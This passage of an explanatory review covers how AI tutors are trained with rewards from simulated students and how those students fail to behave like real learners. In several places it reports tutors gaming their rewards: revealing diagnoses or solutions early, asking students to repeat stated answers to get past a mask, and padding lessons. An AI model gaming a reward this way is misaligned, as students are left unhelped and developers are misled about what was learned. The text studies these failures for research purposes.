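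Tutors in other subjects have learned to leak answers in the same way. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) is a system that teaches groups of medical students by asking them questions. In early experiments, its reward emphasized whether the group reached the right diagnosis, and the tutor learned to reveal the diagnosis early. The developers call this a spoiler shortcut.

### What the student's improvement consists of

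The student takes the test on the problem it has just discussed, with the whole conversation still in its context. A higher solve rate could mean, for example, that the student copied an answer from the transcript, or that it followed the method and applied it again. The test also doesn't measure whether the student would remember anything without the transcript.

At λ = 0, copying explains the result well. The student's accuracy rises 36 points, from roughly 25% to roughly 61%. That is just below the tutor's own accuracy of 66%, and about what one would expect if the student wrote down whatever the tutor said.

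At λ = 0.75, outright leaks can't explain most of the improvement. The judge found leakage in 10.6% of conversations, and even if the student's solve rate in those rose from 25% to 100%, they would contribute only about 8 of the 25 points. But the judges allow a tutor to confirm correct reasoning. Once the student has reached the right number with help and the tutor has confirmed it, the student can pass the test by repeating it. In such cases the solve rate measures whether the student and tutor found the answer together, which is little evidence that the student could find it alone.

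Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They write that "truly learning a topic is measured with a delayed post-test on student transfer", meaning a later test of whether the student can apply what it learned, and they leave such a reward to future work. They also note that they trained with only one student model and did not validate the method with real students. Other studies in the field often lack later tests too. In *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) classified 88 studies of tutoring with language models by the strongest claim about learners that each could support. Ten had measured learning in people, and one of those had tested transfer or delayed retention.

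Two of the PedagogicalRL researchers later worked on *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026), which changes the test. It argues that testing the student on the same problem, with the tutor's words still in view, rewards the tutor for giving away the solution, so the penalty has to counteract the reward. In the paper's system, EDUARDO, the student's final test is a new problem with the same structure. After a lesson on the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, for example, the student gets the same question about 34,034. It can still see its own messages but sees only "(hidden)" in place of each of the tutor's, so the tutor's explanations can help only if they led the student to write something useful.

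PedagogicalRL measures a student's improvement as a share of the maximum possible improvement. A student who goes from 0.28 to 0.46 has gained 0.18 out of a possible 0.72, which gives a score of 0.25.

Macina and colleagues put a released PedagogicalRL tutor and the untrained Qwen model through this test. The trained tutor's students gained 0.22 on the same problem and 0.13 on a new one, compared with 0.18 and 0.14 for the untrained tutor's students. With the tutor's words hidden, most of the advantage that training had shown in the original test disappeared, and on new problems none was left. Leakage rates are also hard to interpret without knowing the judge and the definition used. Macina and colleagues found that the trained tutor handed over the solution in 83% of conversations and the untrained one in 93%, whereas the original study had put the untrained model at 29%. They used a stronger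 judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and different instructions for the tutor and the student, and they count it as a handover if the tutor leaves the student only trivial work.

Hiding the tutor's words did not stop tutors from giving away the solution. EDUARDO also has two pass-or-fail conditions: everything the tutor says must be correct, and it must not give away the solution. When the researchers trained a small version without these conditions, it gave away the solution in 61% of conversations instead of 31%, while the students' gain barely changed (0.23 compared with 0.25). Giving away the solution no longer raised the reward, but without the conditions it didn't lower the reward either. Each version was trained only once, so the exact figures are uncertain.

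Some knowledge can also get past the mask. During development, tutors learned to state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, which put the answer in the student's messages, where the mask did not remove it. EDUARDO's judges now reject conversations where the tutor asks for such repetition.

With both conditions in place, the largest EDUARDO model asked students to justify their reasoning in 21.8% of its teaching moves, up from 9.0% before training, although the reward doesn't include this. But it stopped assigning independent work. Macina and colleagues explain that withdrawing support helps over several problems, while each simulated lesson covers only one. The new test can reward a method only if it helps the student solve a similar problem a moment later, and the student, a language model with fixed weights, retains nothing once the transcript is gone.

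### Rewarding the student's next answer

A test at the end of a lesson gives little information about which message helped. An alternative is to score each message by what the student does next. Scarlatos, Baraniuk and colleagues (2025) do this in *Training LLM-based Tutors to Improve Student Learning Outcomes in Dialogues*, without simulating any further conversation. They use LLMKT, a model derived from knowledge tracing, to read the conversation and estimate the probability that the student's next answer will be correct. Given one correct and one incorrect student answer, LLMKT assigns the higher probability to the correct one about 76% of the time.

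At each point in a recorded lesson, they collected a human tutor's message and alternatives from three language models. They scored each candidate with

score = w × y + (1 − w) × q

Here y is the probability, predicted by LLMKT, that the student's next answer is correct, and q is GPT-4o's rating of the message against a teaching rubric, scaled to between 0 and 1. The rubric's criteria include identifying the student's error and not giving the final answer. The weight w was 0.5. If two candidates' scores differed by more than 0.1, they became a training pair for DPO.

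In one of the study's lessons, a woman buys strawberries at $50 a dozen and sells them at $30 a half dozen. The student has mistaken her $60 of revenue per dozen for profit. GPT-4o works out the profit on half a dozen and asks for the total. Its message gets the top rubric rating, but LLMKT estimates the chance of a correct answer at 0.59, so the score is about 0.80. The trained tutor asks the student to divide $50 by 2 to find the cost of half a dozen. This message also gets the top rating, and the estimated chance of a correct answer is 0.84, so it scores 0.92. If both had been candidates in the training data, the message with the easier question would have been preferred.

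This is also how the method gets most of its improvement. On the test set, the predicted chance of a correct answer after the trained tutor's messages averaged 0.65, compared with 0.49 for GPT-4o and 0.45 for the human tutors. The trained tutor's rubric rating was about the same as GPT-4o's. Scarlatos and colleagues report that the gain came mainly from setting smaller, more concrete tasks. That may be good teaching, since breaking a problem into steps helps a student who is stuck, but it can also turn into the "2+3=?" shortcut. A correct next answer looks the same in both cases, so the method has to rely on the rubric to distinguish them.

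The figure of 0.65 comes from the same LLMKT model that supplied the training scores, so it shows that training worked but not that students would do better. In the recorded lessons, human tutors taught students played by GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, so LLMKT's accuracy on these lessons measures how well it predicts a language model's answers. Scarlatos and colleagues say the most significant limitation of their study is that it involved no real students.

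Two university students ranked messages by how likely each was to lead the student to a correct answer, and they ranked the trained tutor's messages above those of GPT-4o and the human tutors. But the two raters hardly agreed with each other (rank correlation 0.06), and they agreed with LLMKT about as little. People apparently find it very hard to predict a student's next answer from a transcript, so this check can't confirm that LLMKT's predictions are right.

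The design needs no rollouts and, unlike PedagogicalRL, can credit a single message for the answer that immediately follows. However, it gives no credit for a question that helps the student three turns later, and it penalizes a hard question that the student gets wrong but learns from. Adak and colleagues describe the general trade-off between frequent scores, which are easy to learn from but also easy to game, and delayed outcomes, which reflect learning more closely but are noisier and depend more on the simulator.

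### Separating what a student knows from what a student does

PedagogicalRL and Scarlatos and colleagues use simulated students with little internal structure. A Llama student that gives a wrong answer may lack the knowledge, or may have it and make a slip, and researchers can't control the two separately. *PEARL* (Chang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a system from the University of Science and Technology of China and the company iFLYTEK, keeps a record of what its simulated student knows, separate from the process that decides what the student does.

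A language model first breaks the problem into units of knowledge and identifies which units depend on others. Each simulated student starts with only some units mastered, and the simulator updates its record of mastered units after every exchange. The student also has a fixed profile of five traits: activeness, perseverance, comprehension, ability to express ideas, and attention. At each turn, the simulator uses the record and the profile to choose what the student intends to do, such as trying the problem, asking for help or drifting off topic. It then writes the student's message and checks it against that intention.

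This makes it possible to simulate a student who knows the method but gives up easily, or one who keeps trying without the necessary knowledge. The tutor practices each problem in eight conversations, and the student begins all eight with the same knowledge and traits, so differences in reward between them are less likely to come from a better student.

PEARL's student is still a prompted simulator, whereas *StudentSim* (2026) trained a chess tutor with a simulator fitted to real learners. Chang and colleagues checked their simulator by showing experts pairs of replies to the same tutoring conversation, one from a real student and one simulated. The experts picked out the real reply 61.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The figures were 63.3% and 65.3% for two older simulators, so the new one was at best slightly harder to detect. Its behavior varied more, and it sometimes showed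 frustration, which the others never did. The researchers relied on Gemini's ratings to judge whether the simulated student's knowledge changed plausibly during a lesson.

PEARL's reward contains no test after the conversation. A judge model instead scores the finished transcript on eight aspects of teaching:

- accuracy
- control of answer leakage
- completeness
- management of the student's mental load
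- guidance through questions
- prompting the student to reflect
- adaptation to the student
- emotional support

The judge receives the state of the student's knowledge along with the conversation, so it can rate an explanation as premature for one student but appropriate for another who has been stuck for some time. An unfinished lesson gets no credit on any aspect.

Chang and colleagues compare the eight conversations on each aspect separately, divide by the spread on that aspect, and average the results. If they averaged the eight scores directly, an aspect on which conversations differ widely would outweigh the rest. They also round each score to one of five levels so that tiny differences don't affect training. Finally, they subtract a little for extra turns. A score of 0.7, for example, stands for the band from 0.6 to 0.8, and only the 0.1 above the bottom of the band shrinks, by 2%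 per extra turn. Ten extra turns bring the score down to about 0.68. A long lesson's score can never fall below the bottom of its band, so quality still counts for more than brevity.

Without the deduction, reinforcement learning raised the judged quality but lengthened the average lesson from about 7 exchanges to almost 17. Adding the deduction brought lessons back to about 7 exchanges, and the average score on PEARL's own judge rose slightly, from 92.1 to 92.9 out of 100.

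Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no role in the reward, scored the trained tutor at 84.2 and the original model at 69.1. The score for controlling leakage rose from 41.1 to 76.5, and the score for prompting reflection rose from 37.0 to 82.6. In blind comparisons of whole lessons, experienced teachers preferred the trained tutor to the original model about 66% of the time, counting ties as half. They preferred two general-purpose models, GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash, to PEARL by smaller margins.

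The structured student's contribution is harder to measure. The most direct comparison comes from an early stage, in which the tutor learned by imitating recorded lessons. Producing those lessons with the new simulator instead of an older one raised the average score from 79.4 to 81.5. The reinforcement learning that followed raised it much more, but used the new simulator throughout, so the two effects can't be separated. In a cross-simulator test, PEARL beat its starting model by 11 to 15 points with each of three simulated students, including two not used in its reinforcement learning. PEARL's own reward model gave those scores, so the test shows that the improvement carries over to other simulated students, but not that a different judge would find the same improvement.

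PEARL can reward teaching that the other designs miss. If a tutor asks a student to check their reasoning and the student still gets the next answer wrong, Scarlatos and colleagues' method is likely to lower the message's score, while PEARL's judge can reward it for prompting reflection. But PEARL can also reward a lesson that looks like good teaching and leaves the student no better at mathematics. The simulator keeps a running record of what the student has mastered, but the reward doesn't measure how much that record improved, and the student isn't tested afterwards. Like the judge, the teachers rated transcripts. Chang and colleagues say that future work should examine whether a higher reward leads to lasting learning in real students.

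## Misconception tests: whether simulated students stay confused until the right help comes

PedagogicalRL and similar methods reward a tutor when a simulated student later gets the right answer. This reward doesn't teach the tutor to diagnose errors unless the student stays wrong until the right help comes. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026) found that most of the simulated students they tested switch to the right answer after almost any objection. Adak and colleagues list such "fake confusion", which clears up unrealistically fast, among the hazards of training tutors on simulated students.

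### One mistake, three kinds of feedback

Suppose a child works out 82 − 25 by subtracting the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and gets 63. The child has a misconception, a wrong rule that will produce the same kind of mistake in other problems. A teacher who recognizes the rule can explain borrowing, which should usually help more than misreading the error or only asking the child to try again.

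Do and colleagues set up this comparison for about 1,000 problems from each of two collections. Malrule pairs arithmetic problems with wrong answers that follow from known faulty rules. Eedi, from a British mathematics platform of the same name, consists of real multiple-choice questions with labels that link wrong options to misconceptions. The simulator's prompt contains a problem, a wrong answer and the statement that the student believes this answer. The teacher then gives one of three kinds of feedback and asks what the student now thinks:

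- Targeted feedback addresses the misconception behind the wrong answer.
- Misaligned feedback addresses a different misconception that is plausible for the same kind of problem.
- Generic feedback is always "That's not the right answer. Can you try again?"

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, wrote the targeted and misaligned feedback, with instructions not to reveal the answer. The researchers also tried a "reflective" prompt, in which they asked the simulated student to consider whether the feedback related to its approach to the problem.

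### The Selective Flip Score

A flip is a change from the wrong answer to the correct one. If F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of simulated students that flip after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, the Selective Flip Score is

SFS = F_T − (F_M + F_G)/2

A student scores 1 if they always flip after targeted feedback and never after the other two kinds, and 0 if they flip equally often after all three. On Malrule, Llama-3.3-70B flipped after 91% of targeted, 89% of misaligned and 73% of generic messages, so its score is 0.91 − (0.89 + 0.73)/2 = 0.10. The table gives results with the basic prompt for three of the seven models.

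| Simulator | Problems | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Malrule | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Eedi | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Malrule | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Eedi | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.08 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Malrule | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Eedi | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.01 |

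Across all seven models, both collections and both prompts, the score ranged from 0.00 to 0.14, and only the two Llama models exceeded 0.02. The other five corrected themselves 92% to 98% of the time when told only that they were wrong. The reflective prompt made little difference.

Even the Llama scores overstate how much the diagnosis mattered. The formula can also be written as

SFS = (F_T − F_M) + (F_M − F_G)/2

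The first term is the benefit of addressing the right misconception instead of another one. The second is half the benefit of saying something specific, even about the wrong misconception. For Llama-3.3-70B on Malrule, the terms are 0.02 and 0.08, so most of its score doesn't depend on whether the feedback addresses the right misconception. No model in the study had a flip rate more than 7 points higher after targeted feedback than after misaligned feedback.

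Some misaligned feedback may have legitimately helped, because it came from a neighboring misconception and could have drawn attention to the right part of the problem. Generic feedback offers no such help, so its flip rates of 92% and above are the stronger evidence.

### Solving the problem again

Do and colleagues also sorted the replies into six categories. Three of them are easy to see in the subtraction problem:

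- In a correct flip, the student engages with the feedback, for example by saying that it forgot to borrow and then working through 12 − 5 = 7 and 7 − 2 = 5 to reach 57.
- In a sycophantic flip, the student just agrees: "Oh, you're right. The answer is 57."
- In constructive pushback, the student defends 63 and asks why it can't take the smaller digit from the larger in each column.

The other categories are a different wrong answer, keeping the old answer without engaging with the feedback, and confusion with no clear answer.

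Most replies were correct flips, even when the feedback was misaligned or generic, and sycophantic flips were rare. Do and colleagues infer that the model drops the student role, solves the problem from its own knowledge, and presents the result as a student's insight. They still call this sycophantic because the model treats any correction as a reason to abandon the answer.

In one of their transcripts, a simulated student played by a Qwen model has answered 13 to the equation |x + 1| = −14, which has no solution because an absolute value can't be negative. In the misaligned feedback, the teacher warns against splitting the expression inside the bars but doesn't mention negative values. The student replies that it "totally forgot that absolute value can never be negative" and concludes that there is no solution. The teacher hadn't supplied that idea, so it must have come from the model.

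In another test, the simulated student explained its wrong answer before receiving feedback. Several of the stronger models gave coherent explanations that fitted the misconception, but abandoned them just as readily after the feedback. A convincing explanation of an error therefore doesn't show that the simulated student will keep making it.

Do and colleagues also report that models that flip more often after generic feedback have lower scores, and take this as a sign that better problem solvers make worse simulated students. Part of that relationship is arithmetic, because the score subtracts half of F_G. A model that already flips 95% of the time without help also has little room to do better with it.

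A more basic objection is that the prompt gave the simulated student a wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so the model had no stated belief to maintain. In *Too Smart for Its Own Good?*, Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska (2026) studied simulated children whose prompts did specify what they knew and which misconceptions they should keep. They collected cases in which a child played by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat had shown knowledge it wasn't supposed to have, then put the teacher's question from each case to several models. In a third-grade subtraction task, GPT-5.3-chat departed from its profile again in 62% of trials without the preceding conversation and in 70% to 90% with it. Writing a misconception into the prompt evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will keep it, especially in a conversation.

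More capable models generally did better in Xu and colleagues' test, the reverse of what Do and colleagues found. The likely explanation is that a stronger model is better at following an explicit profile and also better at solving the problem when it has no profile to follow. More reasoning effort didn't help consistently, and in conversations GPT-5.5 broke its profile slightly more often with high effort than with none. (Xu and colleagues chose cases that GPT-5.3-chat had already failed, so the percentages don't show how often such failures happen overall, and the choice may flatter the other models.)

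Recorded lessons provide similar evidence. On turns where a real learner made an error, the baseline simulators in *HACHIMI-II* (2026) gave an error-free reply 82% to 93% of the time.

### What a diagnosis earns the tutor

Suppose a developer trains a tutor on one of these simulated students and gives a reward of 1 whenever the student answers correctly after the tutor's message. The tutor's average reward is then the flip rate. With GPT-OSS-120B as the student on Eedi problems, a tutor that identifies the wrong misconception averages 0.95, and one that identifies the right misconception averages 0.97, the same as one that says "try again".

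With Llama-3.3-70B as the simulated student on Malrule problems, a correct diagnosis gets a reward of 0.91 and "try again" gets 0.73. A tutor trained on this reward would therefore learn to say something specific. But a wrong diagnosis gets 0.89, so the tutor would have almost no reason to find out what the student misunderstood. The developer would need about 1,800 simulated answers to each kind of feedback for the 0.02 difference between correct and wrong diagnoses to be twice its standard error, compared with about 35 for the 0.18 difference between a correct diagnosis and "try again".

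A length penalty could make a diagnosis earn less reward than "try again". CollabLLM's penalty for math problems is 0.0005 per token, so a diagnosis that is 40 tokens longer than "try again" loses an extra 0.02. With GPT-OSS-120B as the student, the diagnosis gains at most 0.03 and sometimes nothing.

PedagogicalRL's weak student, Llama-3.1-8B, partly avoids this problem. In Do and colleagues' test, it changed its answer more often after targeted feedback than after generic feedback, by 14 to 22 percentage points, but the difference between targeted and misaligned feedback was only 0 to 7 points. Using a weaker student therefore reduces the reward for saying "try again", but the right diagnosis still doesn't get much more reward than a wrong one.

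Developers can also use a judge to reward diagnosis, as Scarlatos and colleagues do with their rubric. The reward for diagnosing then comes mostly from the judge's rating of the message, and the simulated student provides little evidence that the diagnosis helped.

### How real students respond to being wrong

Do and colleagues reasoned about how a student with a misconception should respond. They didn't give the three kinds of feedback to real students, so the paper has no human flip rates to compare with the simulated ones. Real students also change their answers after hearing that they are wrong, because some slipped or guessed the first time, and on a multiple-choice question they can rule out the option they just tried.

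Some of the missing evidence comes from CK-12, a free American learning platform. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, randomly varied what students saw after a wrong answer in science courses. Some saw either a hint, a paragraph from the lesson, or definitions of key words, while others saw only a prompt to try again.

On a biology question about proteins in cell membranes, 31% of students got the second attempt right after the bare prompt, 69% after a hint explaining the prefix "mono-", and 26% after a hint explaining the word "integral". If the "mono-" hint counts as targeted and the "integral" hint as misaligned, real students score 0.69 − (0.26 + 0.31)/2 = 0.41, about three times the highest score of any simulator in Do and colleagues' tests.

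That question is an unusually clear example, since across 1,336 biology questions, help raised the success rate by only 6.1 points over retrying without help. The two Llama simulators showed a larger gap between targeted and generic feedback, so a small gap alone doesn't show that a simulator is unlike a student. The comparison is rough because most CK-12 questions test recall and the hints don't depend on which mistake the student made.

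The difference between real and simulated students is clearer in how often they recover without help. Schmucker and colleagues' averages imply that real students got roughly half of their unaided retries right in biology, compared with 92% or more for five of the seven simulators. The choice of help also makes more difference for real students. The best and worst help options for the same biology question differed by 23 points on average, although some of that gap is due to chance.

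Evidence from the Eedi platform also suggests that the stronger simulators recover too easily. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team at Google and Eedi, 2025) reports a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15, in which some pupils got a written hint specific to their mistake and others chatted with a tutor. Second attempts were correct 65.4% of the time after the hint, 91.2% after a chat with a human tutor, and 93.0% after a chat with LearnLM supervised by a human tutor. Guessing among the remaining options would give 33.3%. Five of Do and colleagues' simulators got at least 95% of Eedi problems right after one to three sentences of targeted feedback, so they answered correctly more often after a short message than the pupils did after a whole tutoring chat. However, the problems weren't the same, and the trial had no group that heard only "try again", so its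 results can't be used to calculate a human Selective Flip Score.

Programming students may not improve at all in the short run. *A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* (2026) tracked the share of tests that students' programs passed and found that the average change from one submission to the next was near zero for every kind of feedback.

The human data support Do and colleagues' criticism of the strongest simulators, but not their ideal of a student who never overcomes a misconception without a diagnosis. A realistic simulated student would sometimes correct itself when told to try again and often stay wrong after good feedback.

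### Training simulators to update selectively

Do and colleagues also tried to repair the fault by training two small models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the training examples, the student had to switch to the correct answer after targeted feedback, and to push back, keep its answer or express confusion after misaligned or generic feedback. GPT-4o-mini wrote three replies that followed these rules for each problem and type of feedback, then checked them. This produced about 7,100 synthetic examples for Malrule and 6,000 for Eedi.

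Training the simulators to imitate these examples raised Qwen's score by 0.555 on Malrule and 0.250 on Eedi, and Llama's by 0.447 and 0.090. Flips after misaligned and generic feedback fell sharply, while most flips after targeted feedback remained. The smaller gains on Eedi may reflect how similar its misconceptions are, since the check rejected 14.6% of the synthetic replies for Eedi and only 0.2% for Malrule.

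The researchers then tried two further methods, each starting from the imitation-trained models. For DPO, they paired acceptable synthetic replies with the simulator's own unacceptable ones, which changed the scores only modestly. For GRPO, they rewarded the simulator directly for flipping at the right time:

| Feedback | Reward for a flip | Reward for no flip |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted | +1 | −1 |
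| Misaligned or generic | −0.5 | +0.5 |

If the three kinds of feedback are equally common, the expected reward is exactly two-thirds of the Selective Flip Score. GRPO improved on imitation more consistently than DPO did. In three of the four combinations of model and collection, GRPO raised flips after targeted feedback without raising them after misaligned feedback. In the fourth, Llama on Eedi, both rose. Simulators trained on one collection also improved substantially on the other, so they had not just memorized the training problems.

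The repaired simulators are more selective, but they learned this from training examples that follow a fixed rule, in which an accurate diagnosis always works and a bare retry never does. The real pupils and students described above got about a third of their second attempts wrong after a specific hint, and perhaps half right with no help. Do and colleagues did not train a tutor on the repaired simulators. *StudentSim* fits its simulator to real learners, but it also measures responsiveness to guidance by whether the simulator reaches the corrected answer, which does not establish whether the real student would have reached it.

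*AdaTutor* (Ambati, Srivastava and Chaturvedi, 2026) goes further and trains a tutor on a simulated student designed to resist irrelevant feedback. As in PEARL, the simulator keeps a record of what the student knows. After each message from the tutor, a language model decides whether to change the record, then writes the student's answer to match it in a second call.

They tested it on 40 cases from GSM8K, a collection of school math word problems. The record changed in all 40 cases after relevant feedback, but didn't change in any after a request to retry, irrelevant feedback or feedback about a different skill. Giving away the answer also left the record unchanged. The simulated student then got 82.5% of the problems right, but only 7.5% once the researchers removed the answer from view. The test therefore distinguishes repeating an answer from learning a method, which PedagogicalRL's test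 couldn't do.

The second call can still use knowledge that the student is recorded as lacking. In a larger check, an LLM judge rated only 58% of the simulated students' first replies as fully consistent with their assigned gaps and misconceptions.

The simulator also gives the tutor an incentive to use worked examples instead of brief hints. On GSM8K, the simulated students solved 4.3% of the problems before tutoring. After up to five messages from a tutor that gave only brief hints, they had solved 8.4%, compared with 66.4% after worked examples of similar problems. The trained tutor learned to open with a worked example about 80% of the time. That may be good teaching for a student who has never seen the method. But a brief hint mostly reminds students of something they half know, and the simulator can't represent partial knowledge because it records each skill only as mastered, missing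 or replaced by a misconception.

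## Comparison with recorded tutoring: whether simulated students err and learn like real ones

The Selective Flip Score measures only one reaction to one correction. Recordings of real lessons allow a broader test because they contain what the student wrote at every turn. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave language models the beginning of a real tutoring conversation, had them write the student's next message, and compared it with what the student wrote. Prompted simulators did badly on most measures. Training on real students' messages made simulators write much more like students, but barely improved their ability to reproduce the students' mistakes.

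### Predicting the student's next message

The conversations come from the Eedi platform. In each one, a human tutor helps a middle-school student with a multiple-choice question over online chat. The researchers trained simulators on 1,147 conversations and tested them on 382 others. At every turn the simulator saw the real conversation so far, so its errors couldn't build up as they would in a rollout.

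Seven measures compare the simulated message with the real one:

- Act: whether both do the same kind of thing, such as answering, asking for information or just acknowledging the tutor.
- Correctness: whether both are right or both wrong, when the tutor has asked a question.
- Error: whether the simulated student makes the same mistake, when the real student is wrong.
- Knowledge: whether both messages change a knowledge-tracing model's estimate of the student's skills by similar amounts.
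- Meaning: how similar the messages are according to a model that represents meaning as numbers.
- Wording: how much the word sequences overlap.
- Tutor's reply: how well the simulated message predicts what the tutor really said next.

The basic prompted simulator was OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with PedagogicalRL's student prompt, almost unchanged. A reasoning model, GPT-5 mini, also received a description of the criteria. To show the most that prompting could achieve, an "oracle" prompt gave GPT-4.1 a summary of how the real student behaved in that conversation, including the turns still to come. The fine-tuned simulators were small Llama models trained to imitate the real messages. Scarlatos and colleagues then trained these further with DPO, preferring whichever candidate message scored higher on average across the measures. The table shows the larger Llama model, which has 8 billion parameters.

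| Measure | Basic prompt | Reasoning model | Oracle prompt | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Correctness | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| Error | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Knowledge | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Meaning | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Wording | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
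| Tutor's reply | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

Prompted students did worst at reproducing real students' errors. When the real student was wrong, the basic prompt produced the same mistake 2% of the time. Even with the summary, the oracle did so only 19% of the time. Prompted students matched the real students' correctness slightly more often than fine-tuned ones did, but mainly because both prompted and real students usually answered correctly. Every kind of simulator was right more often than the real students.

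Fine-tuning helped most with acts and language. Real students wrote about four words per message, while GPT-4.1 wrote about eleven, even when given a similar conversation as an example. When a tutor asked one student if they were happy to enter an answer, the student wrote "yes", while the reasoning model wrote a punctuated sentence naming the option. The fine-tuned simulators' messages were too short, averaging about two words after DPO. They also rarely asked questions, whereas the prompted simulators asked too many. Each simulator wrote in much the same way whichever student it was playing.

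DPO added little and made the error score slightly worse. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest that too few of the candidate messages contained the real student's mistake for the model to learn from. Three people with experience of teaching or tutoring math checked a sample and found the same pattern. They judged that the simulated student made the real student's mistake in 12 of 49 cases (24%) with the oracle, 3 (6%) after DPO and 2 (4%) with the basic prompt.

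A simulated student can get a low error score even if it makes the same mistakes as real students, at the same rates. Suppose students get a question wrong 40% of the time and make four different mistakes equally often. When a student makes one of these mistakes, a simulator with the same error rates would match it only 10% of the time, because it would answer correctly 60% of the time and divide the other 40% evenly among the four mistakes. Scarlatos and colleagues note that the highest achievable score is unknown.

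The excess of correct answers is more worrying for a reward, but part of it may come from how the models generated text. Apart from the reasoning model, each simulator always chose the most probable next word, so a student who is right 60% of the time can be simulated as right every time. Sampling words according to their probabilities gave longer and more varied messages but lower scores. A developer running rollouts should probably still sample this way, because the average reward depends on how often each outcome happens, not just on which is most likely.

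The knowledge scores are a limited measure of learning. The measure sorts changes in estimated skill into five bins and compares the bins, and two unrelated messages would score about 0.6 by chance. The knowledge-tracing model is also weak. Given a correct and an incorrect later answer, it assigns the higher probability to the correct one only 66% of the time. And a single message can't show whether a student improves over a lesson.

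If simulated students make different errors from real ones, a tutor trained on them practices diagnosing the wrong problems. For example, if real students forget to borrow when subtracting but simulated ones misread the question, training rewards the tutor for telling students to read carefully.

### Errors that follow from what a student knows

A real student's mistake usually has a cause that affects more than one answer. A child who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will get 63 for 82 − 25 and 47 for 71 − 38, but will correctly get 43 for 68 − 25, which needs no borrowing. A prompted simulator can write 63 just as convincingly and then solve 71 − 38 correctly, because only the text connects one answer to the next.

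Yuan and colleagues trace this to the competence paradox, in which a broadly capable model has to behave like someone who knows only part of the subject. They require a simulated student to apply a misconception wherever it is relevant, make mistakes that follow from what it supposedly knows, and otherwise perform at its stated level. The child meets all three requirements, including by getting 68 − 25 right.

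They propose that developers publish an Epistemic State Specification for every simulator. This is an explicit statement of what the student knows and can use at a given moment, where its errors come from, and how instruction changes its knowledge. They distinguish five levels:

- E0: the developer specifies nothing.
- E1: the student has fixed knowledge that doesn't change.
- E2: its knowledge changes with an outside signal, such as its place in the curriculum or a mastery score.
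- E3: explicit misconceptions or incomplete procedures determine its errors.
- E4: data on real learners determine both its knowledge and how that knowledge changes.

By these definitions, PedagogicalRL's student is at E0, PEARL's is closest to E2, and AdaTutor's is at E3. When a simulated student is used to produce a reward, the rule for how its knowledge changes matters most, because it determines which teaching is rewarded. A tutor trained on an E3 student learns whatever works under the developer's theory of learning.

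Yuan and colleagues ran no experiments, and a model can depart from its written profile, as GPT-5.3-chat did when it played children. In *LLM-Based Educational Simulation*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) had five language models play students with different degrees of attention difficulty. The models' questionnaire answers about themselves stayed stable over nine exchanges, but ratings by other models showed the moderate and strong traits fading when the chat was unscripted. Fixed questions about particular school situations removed nearly all of this drift. If limits on knowledge fade similarly, a tutor could earn reward just by keeping the conversation going, and asking the simulated student what it knows wouldn't reveal the problem.

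A program can enforce the specification from outside the model. *BEAGLE* (Wang, Cohn and colleagues, 2026) simulates novices writing Python programs for physics and math tasks. The system tracks which concepts the simulated student has mastered. One language model call then plans within those limits, and a second call writes the code. The second call must follow the plan even if it is flawed, which keeps the model from correcting the error. Some concepts stay blocked until a tutor gives a hint about them.

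With an ordinary prompt, the simulated student solved every task, in six steps on average, and its errors recurred only 8% of the time. With BEAGLE, the student solved 10% of the tasks within 30 steps, and its errors recurred 86% of the time. In a separate test, 71 people tried to tell BEAGLE's work from real students' and were right 52.8% of the time, about what guessing would give.

A high recurrence rate doesn't by itself show that a simulated student is realistic, and it is partly built in, since a blocked concept always produces errors. An older rule-based simulator had a recurrence rate of 92% but solved no problems. BEAGLE fits how students move between planning, coding and checking to logs of nine real sessions, but it uses standard values for the rates of learning, guessing and slipping. People may therefore find its simulated student's work convincing even if that student learns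 much faster or slower than a real one.

### Improvement with practice

People usually improve quickly at first and then more slowly. Psychologists describe this with the power law of practice:

E(n) = A × n^(−α) + ε

E(n) is the error rate on the nth attempt, α sets how fast errors decline, and ε is the error rate that remains after long practice. If A is 0.6, α is 0.5 and ε is 0, the error rate falls from 60% on the first attempt to 30% on the fourth and 15% on the sixteenth.

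In *CogEvolution*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared simulated error rates over 100 practice attempts with those of real eighth-graders, using six months of data from 1,245 students. They describe the curves of ordinary prompted models as nearly flat, with a fit to the human curve of 0.45 to 0.61, where 1 is perfect. A simulator that added knowledge tracing reached 0.78, but its error rate fell in too straight a line. Their own system, which revises its record of the student's knowledge after each exercise, reached 0.92, but only 0.51 without those revisions.

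The exact figures are hard to trust because, under the paper's formula, a completely flat line can't score above zero, yet the "nearly flat" curves score around 0.5. The comparison with and without revisions is still reasonable evidence that a simulated student needs some changing state to improve with practice.

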